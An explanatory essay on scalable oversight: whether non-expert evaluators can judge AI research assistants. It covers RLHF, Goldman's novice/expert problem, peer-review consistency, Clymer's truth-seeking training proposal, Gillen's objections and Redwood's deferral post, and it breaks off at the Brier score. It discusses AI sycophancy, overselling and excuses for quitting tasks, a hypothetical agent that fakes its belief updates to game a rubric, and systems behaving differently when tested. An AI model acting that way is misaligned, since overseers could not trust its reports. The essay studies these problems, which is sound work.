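# Scalable oversight of AI research assistants: can evaluators judge research beyond their own expertise?

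## What can a non-expert go on when judging expert research?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks where an unaided supervisor cannot reliably tell good work from bad. Research is one of those tasks. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that leading AI laboratories now use language models to search the literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments. The people who receive the results often could not have produced them. A research assistant here is an AI system that investigates an open question and reports what it found. The evaluator is the person (or the model standing in for a person) who grades that work in training or decides whether to rely on it.

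Much of the writing on this problem comes from alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers hope to delegate part of their own work to AI assistants and would then have to judge the results. People in other fields can face the same difficulty.

Suppose a manager at a water utility, trained in accounting, asks a research assistant whether a cheaper pipe lining will leach harmful compounds into drinking water over twenty years. The assistant's forty-page report concludes that the lining is safe and puts the chance of a problem at 2%. She has to sign or refuse the order by Friday. She cannot judge the chemistry, but she can check that the references exist and that the report does not contradict itself, and she can ask the assistant to explain its reasoning. It is not clear how much any of this would help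 her judge whether the conclusion is right.

### Training on human ratings

Developers meet the same difficulty earlier, when they train the assistant. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then repeatedly adjust the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

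The study by Bao and colleagues gives a clear view of the middle step. They asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses drawn from the scientists' own recent preprints, and 6,749 people returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The team turned these into pairs (this scientist rated hypothesis A above hypothesis B for novelty) and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry rule, a formula that converts comparisons into scores. In its basic form the rule is

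P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the model learns to assign. For biology, the trained model agreed with the scientist's own preference on 69% of unseen pairs for novelty and 67% for probability of being true. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, however. The score r(A) records how readily raters choose A, for whatever reason they choose it.

That is harmless as long as raters' mistakes are random. Suppose they choose between a correct answer and a wrong one and pick the correct one 60% of the time. Each rating is weak evidence, but the correct answer's fitted score comes out about 0.4 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)), and more ratings make that estimate more precise. If the wrong answer is better written and raters pick it 60% of the time, its score comes out about 0.4 higher instead, and more ratings make that estimate more precise too. So RLHF tolerates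 careless raters fairly well but fails when raters tend to make the same mistake.

The scientists in the study rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable, and were more willing to adopt them. Ideas close to an expert's own work may be more likely to be true. The ratings alone can't settle that, and a reward model trained on them will learn the preference either way. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve what people believe, makes the more general point that it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

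### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and what to grade

How much this matters depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about them. Plenty of fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. The problem is the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century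 physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

The manager's report contains both crisp work, such as computing an average, and fuzzy work that is hard to supervise, such as judging whether six months of laboratory data support a claim about twenty years in the ground.

An evaluator who lacks the expertise to check a conclusion can grade the process that produced it. Process grading considers which sources the assistant searched, whether it looked for evidence against its first guess, how much it changed its view in response to evidence, and whether it reported the tests that went badly. Outcome grading scores the conclusion itself, which takes little effort and is hard to improve on when a task has a clear answer. On hard-to-supervise tasks the evaluator has no answer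 key, so proposals to train assistants for truth-seeking emphasize process.

Process grading is limited by how much of the process a non-expert can judge, and many steps in a piece of research take as much expertise to judge as the conclusion does. An accountant can see that the assistant cited eleven studies, but not that it should have excluded four of them for using the wrong solvent. Even a perfect process grade is only indirect evidence about the answer, because careful research can reach a false conclusion and sloppy research can reach a true one.

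### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can judge between two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own in the field, or none she trusts, and no time to become an expert. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record. He thought an earlier philosopher, John Hardwig, had been too bleak in holding that a layperson's reliance on an expert must be blind.

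Goldman's most useful distinction is between esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine, and exoteric statements, whose truth she can. An expert's argument usually consists largely of esoteric statements, so the novice can rarely accept it on its merits. But if two experts debate and one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the answers. Goldman also considered quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but called them problematic because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

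A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so a non-expert can learn almost nothing from how fluently an AI assistant answers. Unanswered objections remain more useful as evidence, provided someone competent raises them. This is part of the reasoning behind having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

Agreement among experts looks like stronger evidence, and here Goldman did the arithmetic. Let H be the disputed claim and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. X's belief should move the novice according to a ratio: how likely X was to believe H if H is true, divided by how likely X was to believe it if H is false. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by a second ratio:

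P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y copies X, Y is certain to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. Suppose the manager starts at even odds and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's support raises her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the first expert's followers agree instead, she stays at 80% no matter how many there are.

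The second expert could also be another run of the same assistant. Suppose the manager submits her question five more times and reads "safe" each time. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so an arithmetic mistake in one run may not recur in the next. Repeating the question therefore filters out chance errors, but not errors the model learned in training, because every run uses the same weights, the numbers that training sets. Occasional disagreement between runs doesn't by itself make their agreement evidence. On Goldman's analysis, a follower who agrees only 40% of the time still adds nothing if that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

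Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training methods to make AI research more correlated than human research, but they argue for this rather than measure it. Consulting another company's model may help less than expected. Bao and colleagues gathered hypotheses from 26 models made by eight providers and found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies, possibly because the companies' methods and data have become similar. Models that reason at length before answering did diverge from one another, so the kind of model seems to have mattered more than the company that made it. Similar ideas also do not show that models share errors, which is what matters when judging research.

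In *When experts disagree*, David Coady disputes Goldman's treatment of numbers. He grants that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general and thinks the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. His objection could apply to people, because a follower may have picked her guru with some discernment, and her agreement would then give the novice a little evidence about the guru. A copy of a model made no such choice, so Goldman's argument looks safer for AI systems than for people.

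Appraisal by others covers degrees, licences and professional reputation. Goldman treats these as indirect agreement, since an examiner certifies a candidate who has mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiner's field considers fundamental. For an AI assistant, the rough equivalents are benchmark scores and the verdicts of other AI systems, but those verdicts are weak evidence so far. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rubric as their scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, and the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Human appraisal is also no longer fully independent of the systems being appraised. *FARS* (2026) reports that when volunteers reviewed papers written by an automated research system, 74.5% of the reviews disclosed help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

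Interest and bias are among the easier things for a novice to find out about a human expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can use that difference without knowing any oncology. An AI assistant draws no fee, but training it on approval can pull its answers towards what raters like. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of relying on AI, which seems too generous to systems that developers train this way and sell for money. No disclosure statement reveals the effect of this training, and comparing copies of an assistant will not expose a bias they all share. The nearest human case is a bias that runs through an entire discipline, which Goldman thought especially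 hard for outsiders to see.

The remaining evidence is track record, which he considered perhaps the novice's best. Novices can use it because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could judge at first. For example, hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A novice who sees somebody repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without being one.

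A track record is easier to build for an AI system than for a person. An evaluator can ask an assistant thousands of questions with known answers, and Forethought points out that researchers can control what information an AI system has seen and rerun the test. In the same essay, Forethought calls for longer records of AI systems getting important real-world questions right or wrong. But each record covers only one model. Goldman allows a novice to extend some trust from a proven expert to the people that expert trained. It is less clear that a model's record justifies trusting its successor, since a new round of training can improve some abilities and damage others. A record also can include only questions that someone has eventually answered, and the manager's question won't be resolved for twenty years.

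### Whether to defer

Suppose the record is excellent all the same. The manager could then drop her own reasons and adopt the assistant's answer, or she could weigh the answer together with whatever else she knows. Lange calls the first policy AI preemptionism. The argument for it is that if a source is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own judgement makes the result less accurate.

Lange rejects the policy, partly because AI systems lack what he calls failure markers. A human expert who reaches the limits of her knowledge may hesitate, contradict herself, or break the norms of her field, and people around her can notice. He proposes that users treat an AI system's output as one strong reason among others. They should withhold or revisit deference, in his view, when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,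 when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The point about failure markers fits a medical image classifier better than a research assistant, because assistants built on language models write out their reasons and hedge freely. An evaluator cannot tell by looking whether the hedges fall where the errors are. If they don't, she may be worse off than with a system that expressed no doubt, because she will focus on the wrong places.

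The four conditions are more practical, and the last suits non-experts particularly well. The manager knows no polymer chemistry, but she may know that her utility's water is unusually acidic, and she can check whether the report took this into account. The condition about recurring errors helps her less, since it applies only if someone able to recognise the errors has already found them.

All of this differs from the evaluator trying to settle the chemistry herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper in the debate that Goldman started, separates assessing the issue from assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it, and regards the first as extremely unpromising for a novice. Process grading falls between the two, because the evaluator examines the work but only the exoteric part of it.

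### How far experts agree with one another

A non-expert's judgements can be useful without matching an expert's perfectly, because experts disagree with one another. The best measurements of this disagreement come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers twice sent about a tenth of submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger repeat of 2021.

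| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits to expect from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Two committees that each accept a share p of papers at random would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 35.1% at an acceptance rate of 22.7%. The experts disagreed about a third less often than that.

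Most papers get rejected, which inflates the 77% agreement between the two committees. A reviewer who rejected every paper unread would have disagreed with a 2021 committee on 22.7% of them, slightly fewer than a second committee of experts did. Anyone who reports that non-experts "agree with experts 75% of the time" should therefore also report the score a rater with no information would get. The fourth row of the table is more informative, since it shows that about half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

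Not all of this disagreement is error. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled the papers on which the two committees split. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee had been right. Counting the flagged borderline cases as agreement lowers the 2021 split rate to 16.0%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

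Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement is a matter of opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after removing harshness was opinion that no other reviewer shared. They also checked citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citation impact (0.05). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a crude measure of worth, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, but the result suggests that expert reviewers can identify weak work and are poor at ranking the rest. If so, a training signal built from expert ratings would be useful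 for filtering out bad research but much less useful for choosing between two pieces that both look competent.

Later estimates are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees for 2017 to 2025, and estimated disagreement at 20–25% with no robust trend. The statistical model behind this estimate somewhat understated the disagreement NeurIPS observed in 2021 when set to four reviewers per paper. Bao and colleagues found that, across 46 conferences in several fields, two reviewers preferred the same one of two papers 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

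Replacing the human committees with AI ones would make decisions more uniform. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more than human committees do, although some pairings of models from different families did worse than a random baseline. But decisions can be consistent and have nothing to do with merit. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers according to how many references they list.

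### Is checking easier than producing?

Hopes for human oversight depend heavily on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some work. In Goldman's example, the untrained owner of a broken air-conditioning system doesn't know which treatment will fix it, but she can watch a technician apply one and see the system return to normal. She can recognise the result quickly and without training, and since thousands of possible treatments would have failed, a technician who succeeds repeatedly is unlikely to be guessing. Code that has to pass a good set of tests is similar.

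Among the papers on which the two NeurIPS experiment committees disagreed, Beygelzimer and colleagues found some where one committee had caught a significant problem that the other had missed, including incorrect proofs, methodological flaws and close prior work. The committees that missed these problems consisted of people in the field, and nearly every submission had at least three reviews. The incorrect proofs are the most surprising, because proving a result is a standard example of a crisp task, with a clear criterion for success. But applying that criterion to several pages of mathematical prose takes hours, and the conference's review form allowed reviewers to call themselves "fairly confident" while noting that they had not carefully checked the mathematics. If the proofs had been written in a formal language, a computer could have checked them.

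Claims about prior work are even harder to check, and no formal language helps. To confirm that nobody has published an idea before, a reviewer has to search about as widely as the author should have. The water manager faces this problem with her report's claim that no published study has found leaching from this lining in acidic water. She can open every study the assistant cites, but to find any it left out, she would have to repeat the search herself.

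## How is training an assistant to seek the truth supposed to work?

An assistant that learns from a person's ratings learns the person's mistakes too. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer calls this worry "garbage in, garbage out" and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Both doubt that developers who cannot tell good alignment research from bad can hand that research to AI systems.

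Yudkowsky put the problem to Clymer as a thought experiment set in 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wants an AI that will honestly say whether the foundation's expectation of human-level AI around 2050 comes from groundless thinking and social conformity. The foundation may train the AI only on material the foundation itself has produced. Whenever it runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says that the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation believes. Yudkowsky asked how approval and disapproval from these judges could produce an AI with better opinions than theirs. Other readers thought this was unfair to the foundation, since 2050 was the middle of a wide range and the forecast in question gave a probability of about 15% to dates before 2036, but the example would work with any group that has a shared blind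 spot.

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, compares the developer to a client who hires an expert. The expert may deliver work that looks right to the client and hide its problems. The two may also misunderstand each other without realizing it. Or a well-meaning expert may give up on the client's muddled instructions, do what seems best, and guess wrong about what the client wanted. The expert conceals something only in the first case. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on how much thinking anyone can outsource.

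Critics call the likely product slop, meaning work with flaws so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Wentworth later claimed that the typical route to catastrophe is slop rather than scheming, in which a system behaves well so that it can pursue other aims later. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay on how to reduce slop, treats this claim as plausible. One reader asked how a laboratory whose AI produces slop could build more powerful AI, since the AI's ideas for improving itself should be slop too. A possible answer is that work on capabilities contains more tasks with clear measures of success. A coding test can show whether a new model scores higher, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a safety argument is sound.

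### Clymer's procedure

Clymer published a proposal called training for truth-seeking in February 2025. Developers would train agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do, and to report what they find about as faithfully. Graders would need to recognise when an agent takes effective steps to improve its beliefs, even if it starts from poor ones. They would not need accurate beliefs of their own. Clymer compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide the stone but don't place it on the target themselves.

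Developers begin by choosing research questions on which the graders have no fixed opinion. Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. He grants that this reduces bias but doesn't remove it. A grader who has never thought about the minimum wage may still be influenced by a general feeling that government should stay small.

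An agent then researches the question, and the grader scores how the agent changed its views in response to evidence and whether it named the important uncertainties. The scores become the training signal, as they do in RLHF, but the graders look at different things.

Developers repeat this under different conditions to get several agents. Clymer expects the choice of graders to affect how the agents think, so some might "think like republicans" and others "think like democrats". As a baseline, he suggests training agents to imitate how the most reasonable people from every ideological camp seek the truth. The agents then do research for a long time and debate one another, and the developers use their conclusions.

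When agents start from the same underlying model but are trained with different graders, debate among them can expose a bias that came from one set of graders. It is less likely to expose a bias they all inherited from that model, because the graders affect only the last part of training.

Clymer says that developers have to test experimentally whether any of this works. They could withhold everything written after 2020 from training, then see how well the agents forecast later events and whether they rediscover later findings, including the alignment research of 2020 to 2025. The answers are already known, so nobody has to rely on a grader's impression. However, rediscovery only shows that an agent can get as far as people have, and an agent that shares the errors people still make would pass.

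### Scoring two reports

The rubric below is invented for Clymer's student-loan example. The question is whether a cap on government student loans would cut university enrolment by more than 5% within three years. The grader has a mild hunch that it would. Two agents investigate and find the same two studies of earlier caps, neither of which detected much change in enrolment.

Agent A starts at an 80% probability of a large fall. It mentions the studies in a footnote, calls them unrepresentative without giving a reason, and ends at 85%. Agent B also starts at 80%. It describes both studies, lowers its estimate to 35%, and explains that the answer depends mainly on whether private lenders would replace the lost loans. It adds that it tried to check this against bank data but could not get it for most states.

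| What the grader scores (0 to 2 points each) | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a probability before and after the main evidence | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for evidence against its first guess | 1 | 2 |
| Moves its estimate in the direction of the evidence, by an amount it justifies | 0 | 2 |
| Names the uncertainty that matters most | 0 | 2 |
| Reports failed or unfinished work | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

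The grader gives no points for the conclusion itself. If she had scored by agreement with her hunch, agent A would have won, because it ended up more confident of that hunch than when it began. She gave agent A one point in the fifth row because it reported no failures and she couldn't tell whether there had been any.

The third row is harder to score than it looks. Agent B lowered its estimate from 80% to 35%, which moves the odds from 4:1 to about 0.54:1. To do that, it had to treat the two studies' results as about 7.4 times likelier if caps have little effect than if caps cause a large fall. That could be right. But if both of the earlier caps were small and took effect during an economic boom, the results might be only 1.5 times likelier, and the estimate should have fallen only to 73%. An economist might know which figure is closer. The grader can see that agent B moved in the right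 direction, and she can read its justification, but she has little to go on in judging the amount. Unless someone finds a way to measure belief updating without an expert, a non-expert will do worst on the row that best indicates the quality of the research.

### The premises

Clymer does not set out his argument as a list, but it needs at least five premises:

1. Graders can recognise good updating when they see it.
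2. The agents' reports are faithful to what the agents believe and did.
3. The grading does not reward agreement with the grader or skill at persuading her.
4. The behaviour carries over from questions that people can grade to harder ones that they can't.
5. The agents are not egregiously misaligned at the start and stay that way as their research grows more complex.

An egregiously misaligned system pursues aims of its own, such as maximum approval or power, while appearing to do its job. If all five premises hold, the agents should eventually reach better conclusions than people would have without them. Clymer thinks the developer should then defer to the agents.

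The first premise comes from his reply to Yudkowsky, in which he agreed that training agents to repeat their developers' current opinions would be far worse than giving people more time to think. He wrote that when training a successor, he would mainly try to understand whether it appears to update its views as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. This helps only if graders judge reasoning better than they judge conclusions. That is plausible for the loan question, but less so for Yudkowsky's judges, who would probably accept a reassuring essay's reasoning along with its conclusion.

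Clymer illustrates how the second premise could fail. An agent might learn more than any human knows about whether to abolish the minimum wage, and still tell politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. He points out that this would be consistent with its training, which taught it to make its reasoning look reasonable to people. He finds it plausible that AI systems will be egregiously sycophantic by default, and does not claim that his method works as is.

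On the fourth premise, he reasons that agents whose abilities never extend to complex tasks are not yet catastrophically dangerous, so developers can assume that the abilities will carry over somehow. The remaining question is whether accurate reporting will carry over too. He hopes that agents will correct themselves and one another as the work gets harder. His earlier essay on handing AI development to AI systems (he calls this "passing the buck") compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A slightly harder task nudges the ball, and it rolls back as the agents find and fix what went wrong. A large enough jump in difficulty would knock it out of the bowl. He says in that essay that he does not know whether real systems behave this way.

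He thinks the fifth premise is the proposal's main weakness and wants safety researchers to concentrate on it. He asks only that agents "mostly perform their work earnestly", as people mostly do, and be no more sycophantic than the people they replace.

Current systems may not meet even this standard. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes sloppy work, overselling, and nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task is complete. The account rests mostly on one person's experience with two earlier Claude models, often on hard tasks, which according to the post probably make such behaviour more common or easier to see. It is also hard to tell whether the models believe their excuses. If they do, the problem is more poor judgement than dishonesty, but the evaluator gets a misleading report either way.

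One reader asked Clymer whether an agent could stay aligned but stop seeking the truth, or whether the fourth and fifth premises are the same. A reader of his earlier essay had described a case where the two differ. A kind and well-behaved musician takes charge of a country's economy and makes terrible decisions. His kindness was real, but he lacks skills that the new job requires. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the agents are as skilled as top human experts. So ruling out deception would not be enough, because an honest agent can also go wrong on an unfamiliar kind of question without any change in its manner.

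### Better than people would otherwise conclude

Clymer asks whether the agents' conclusions would be better than the ones people would otherwise reach, rather than whether the agents would be right, because a developer has to rely on somebody. Human researchers also have biases and seek approval from their peers, so an objection that applies equally to them and to the agents gives the developer no reason to prefer the humans.

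A developer can let AI agents complete a piece of safety work alone or keep people overseeing it. Clymer's earlier essay gives two conditions under which letting the agents work alone is safer. The agents must be better than the people they replace at everything the task requires. They must also be more trustworthy, which he defines as being about as safe in use as they appeared in testing. He expects the second condition to be harder to verify. Keeping people involved is also risky, since they can make mistakes or leak secrets.

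Clymer describes the standard differently in different places. In some, the agents must reach far better opinions than people hold now. In others, they must do better than people otherwise would. In his reply to Yudkowsky, they must do at least as well as the best humans would if given a lot of time. An agent could improve on today's opinions about alignment, many of which are hasty, and still fall well short of what a good research group would conclude after ten years. The right comparison depends on how long the developer can wait.

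Knowing which adviser is more accurate also doesn't settle whether to act on that adviser's advice. Suppose the water manager's own verdicts on pipe linings are right 55% of the time and the assistant's are right 65% of the time, so she should prefer the assistant's. But suppose approving the lining saves £2 million if it is safe and costs £10 million if it is not. With a 65% chance that "safe" is correct, approval has an expected value of 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 10, a loss of £2.2 million, and she should refuse the order or pay for more tests. Clymer acknowledges in the earlier essay that he compares handing over with continued human oversight and does not try to estimate the absolute risk.

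Clymer's case for imitation relies on the same comparison. If developers could build faithful simulations of the most reasonable people, he argues, trusting the simulations would by definition be at least as good as trusting the people. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he suggested that a simulation of Yudkowsky that can do three months of work could help build one that can do six, and so on to decades. Another commenter objected that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so many short efforts cannot always replace one long one, and that the organisation Ought had tried roughly this without success. Clymer answered that he had meant the scheme as an illustration. In practice, he expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks a computer can check, with a little training on hard-to-check tasks at the end. He thought most of the disagreement was about that last step.

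### Gillen's objections

Jeremy Gillen, who had argued with Clymer about these questions in 2023, disputed the proposal. He said he vaguely remembered Clymer thinking then that AI with narrow skills, such as writing code, would be enough to speed up safety research. Now Clymer wanted agents that could do research as well as the best humans, and he was still optimistic. Gillen criticized how Clymer had updated his beliefs, writing that he would get negative reward for it if he were an AI.

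He later called this a semi-serious joke, but it shows how hard process grading can be. When a person's reasons change but his conclusion stays the same, a grader can't tell from the change alone whether he has found better reasons for something true or is defending the conclusion after his original reasons failed.

Gillen's main objection is that changing what graders look at would not get rid of slop. An AI trained to look as though it updates its beliefs virtuously will learn to look very virtuous, and graders would again need time and expertise to rank its output by real virtue. In the loan example, agent C thinks from the start that a large fall in enrolment has a 35% chance, but it writes that it began at 95% and describes how two studies changed its mind. It also names a deep-sounding uncertainty that hardly affects the answer and admits to one harmless failed search. It scores 10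 out of 10, the same as agent B. Developers could catch this crude deception by recording the agent's estimates while it works, instead of accepting its own account afterwards, but they would then depend on those estimates being honest.

Clymer answered the general worry about slop by saying that developers would be training agents to look for subtle mistakes in their own work. Agents that really behave this way will find such mistakes, he wrote, "insofar as humans identify the subtle mistakes they make". That is a large concession, because graders who miss a kind of mistake cannot reward an agent for finding it. Clymer's argument therefore needs the general habit of looking for errors to extend to kinds that no grader has noticed, so the first premise depends heavily on the fourth.

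Gillen also thought that Clymer was treating agents as either earnest or conniving. He said that an agent could also be in between, for example if it isn't sure what it wants or if its goals depend heavily on its surroundings, as a status-seeker's do. He said every AI that developers train will be in between, and he doubted that a group of such agents would keep one another on course.

Clymer answered that people have these failings too. He guessed that humanity would probably still solve the safety problem if given a very long time, because societies build institutions that correct earlier ones. He also expected that developers could make AI agents considerably more aligned than most people. As an example, he said that Claude seems to care about the law.

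Gillen was unpersuaded. He said most groups of people set to work on alignment would at some point decide to do something else, so an AI's likeness to humans is not reassuring. People's instability is at least familiar: a lawyer may realise that he doesn't care about the law and become a monk, and others have seen similar changes before. Nobody has comparable experience of how an AI's goals might shift after years of reflection, and its lawful behaviour now is weak evidence about that. Gillen's argument seems stronger. Human institutions have often corrected themselves, but they took generations to do it, and their members could recognise one another's failings.

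The two disagreed less about imitation. Gillen was enthusiastic about training AI systems to imitate many particular people, and thought such systems could be very useful for quickly examining the output of stranger AI systems. He wasn't sure they could do much original research. He also thought that developers who could build truly faithful simulations would already have solved most of the alignment problem, so an argument that starts from such simulations assumes most of the solution.

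He also argued that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate. A deceptive agent could then work carefully where someone can check it and carelessly elsewhere, which would limit how much a test can show. Developers could prevent an agent from telling the difference only by severely restricting what it knows, and he thought that might cripple it for many kinds of research.

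### Redwood's version

In February 2026, a year after Clymer's proposal, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* addressed the same problem on a larger scale. The post uses "defer" to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and so assumes much of Clymer's fifth premise.

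Redwood Research sets a similar target. The AI systems should have knowledge, reasoning and judgement that compete with those of top human experts in safety research, apply them with about as much effort as those experts would, and keep this up through the equivalent of decades of human work. Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty lies in matching the experts over any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending the period is easier. It does not think that disagreement among the experts rules out the target. Where people broadly agree on what good reasoning involves, as with calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true), developers could aim above the human level.

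The post presents a less hopeful view of the training method than Clymer does. It expresses doubt that purely process-based feedback would produce sufficiently capable systems in many relevant situations, and argues that pure imitation would fall further short. It also describes as plausible that training on observed behaviour is a very bad way to get AI systems to try hard at conceptual work, where people are often confused themselves. It gives one reason for hope, which is that people also learn largely from this kind of feedback and many turn out decent.

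Developers could test an AI system in a field that people understand better than alignment. For example, the system could start from an early state of string theory, with later work removed from its training data, and researchers could compare its progress with what physicists went on to find. Redwood Research expects tests in analogous fields to be the most thorough, though they are laborious and don't cover strategic decisions well. Developers could also test whether an AI system can reproduce or improve on unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have some.

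Forecasting can test whether a system seeks the truth, as long as developers have not trained it on forecasting. They would give the system large resources, ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce, and see whether it works out how to forecast well. Success would suggest a general willingness to get things right. A system already trained on thousands of forecasts might succeed only because it had learned that particular skill.

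Developers can also evaluate AI systems much as an employer would, by watching them do real work or by interviewing them. Clymer's earlier essay values interviews because the most capable people he knows are also great talkers who can answer his arguments faster than he can respond. Goldman warned about this kind of quick, smooth reply. An expert interviewer can still expose ignorance, but interviews are much less useful to a non-expert, who would be judging mainly by manner.

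Redwood Research acknowledges that all of these tests have weaknesses. The system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes may end up with one that does well on little besides the tests. In conceptual work, graders who put in more effort do not reliably get a more accurate answer to compare with, so a system trained on their judgement may learn only to approximate that judgement.

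The length of the work is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Suppose a system will work alone for six months at 50 times human speed, doing the equivalent of 25 years of human work. A trial a fifth as long would cover five years of human work, so developers would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five. Reviewing the trial is harder, because in fields where checking work is not much easier than producing it, people might need many months or even years to assess that much work.

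Because no test is likely to give high confidence, much depends on what the first systems do next. Redwood Research hopes for what it calls a Basin of Good Deference, in which systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems therefore need not be perfect. Like the agents in Clymer's ball-in-a-bowl analogy, they have to repair damage, but they also have to improve each new generation's judgement beyond what more capability would bring by default.

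According to the post, something like the basin probably exists, but it is unclear how hard it is to reach. The post puts the chance that systems with a good start would manage the risks at over 90%, with a question mark, even if they had only about a month's lead. This estimate is a guess, and it leaves open how anyone would recognise a good start. Making later deference go well is itself a task whose results people cannot check effectively. If the first systems shared a blind spot with the people who graded them, they might mistake its effects for good judgement and train it into their successors.

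Companies might create some blind spots deliberately. An AI system with good judgement might conclude that the company training it has been reckless, and an honest one would say so, at least to the company's staff. Redwood Research expects companies to have a reason to train systems out of this behaviour, or to avoid building systems that reason well enough to notice.

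## Can good belief updating be measured and trained?

The grader in the student-loan example could not tell whether agent B had lowered its estimate by the right amount. Researchers have looked for ways to score belief updating without an expert in the subject. They compare an assistant's probabilities with later events, look for patterns in how the probabilities move, or check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

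### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, compares a stated probability with what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

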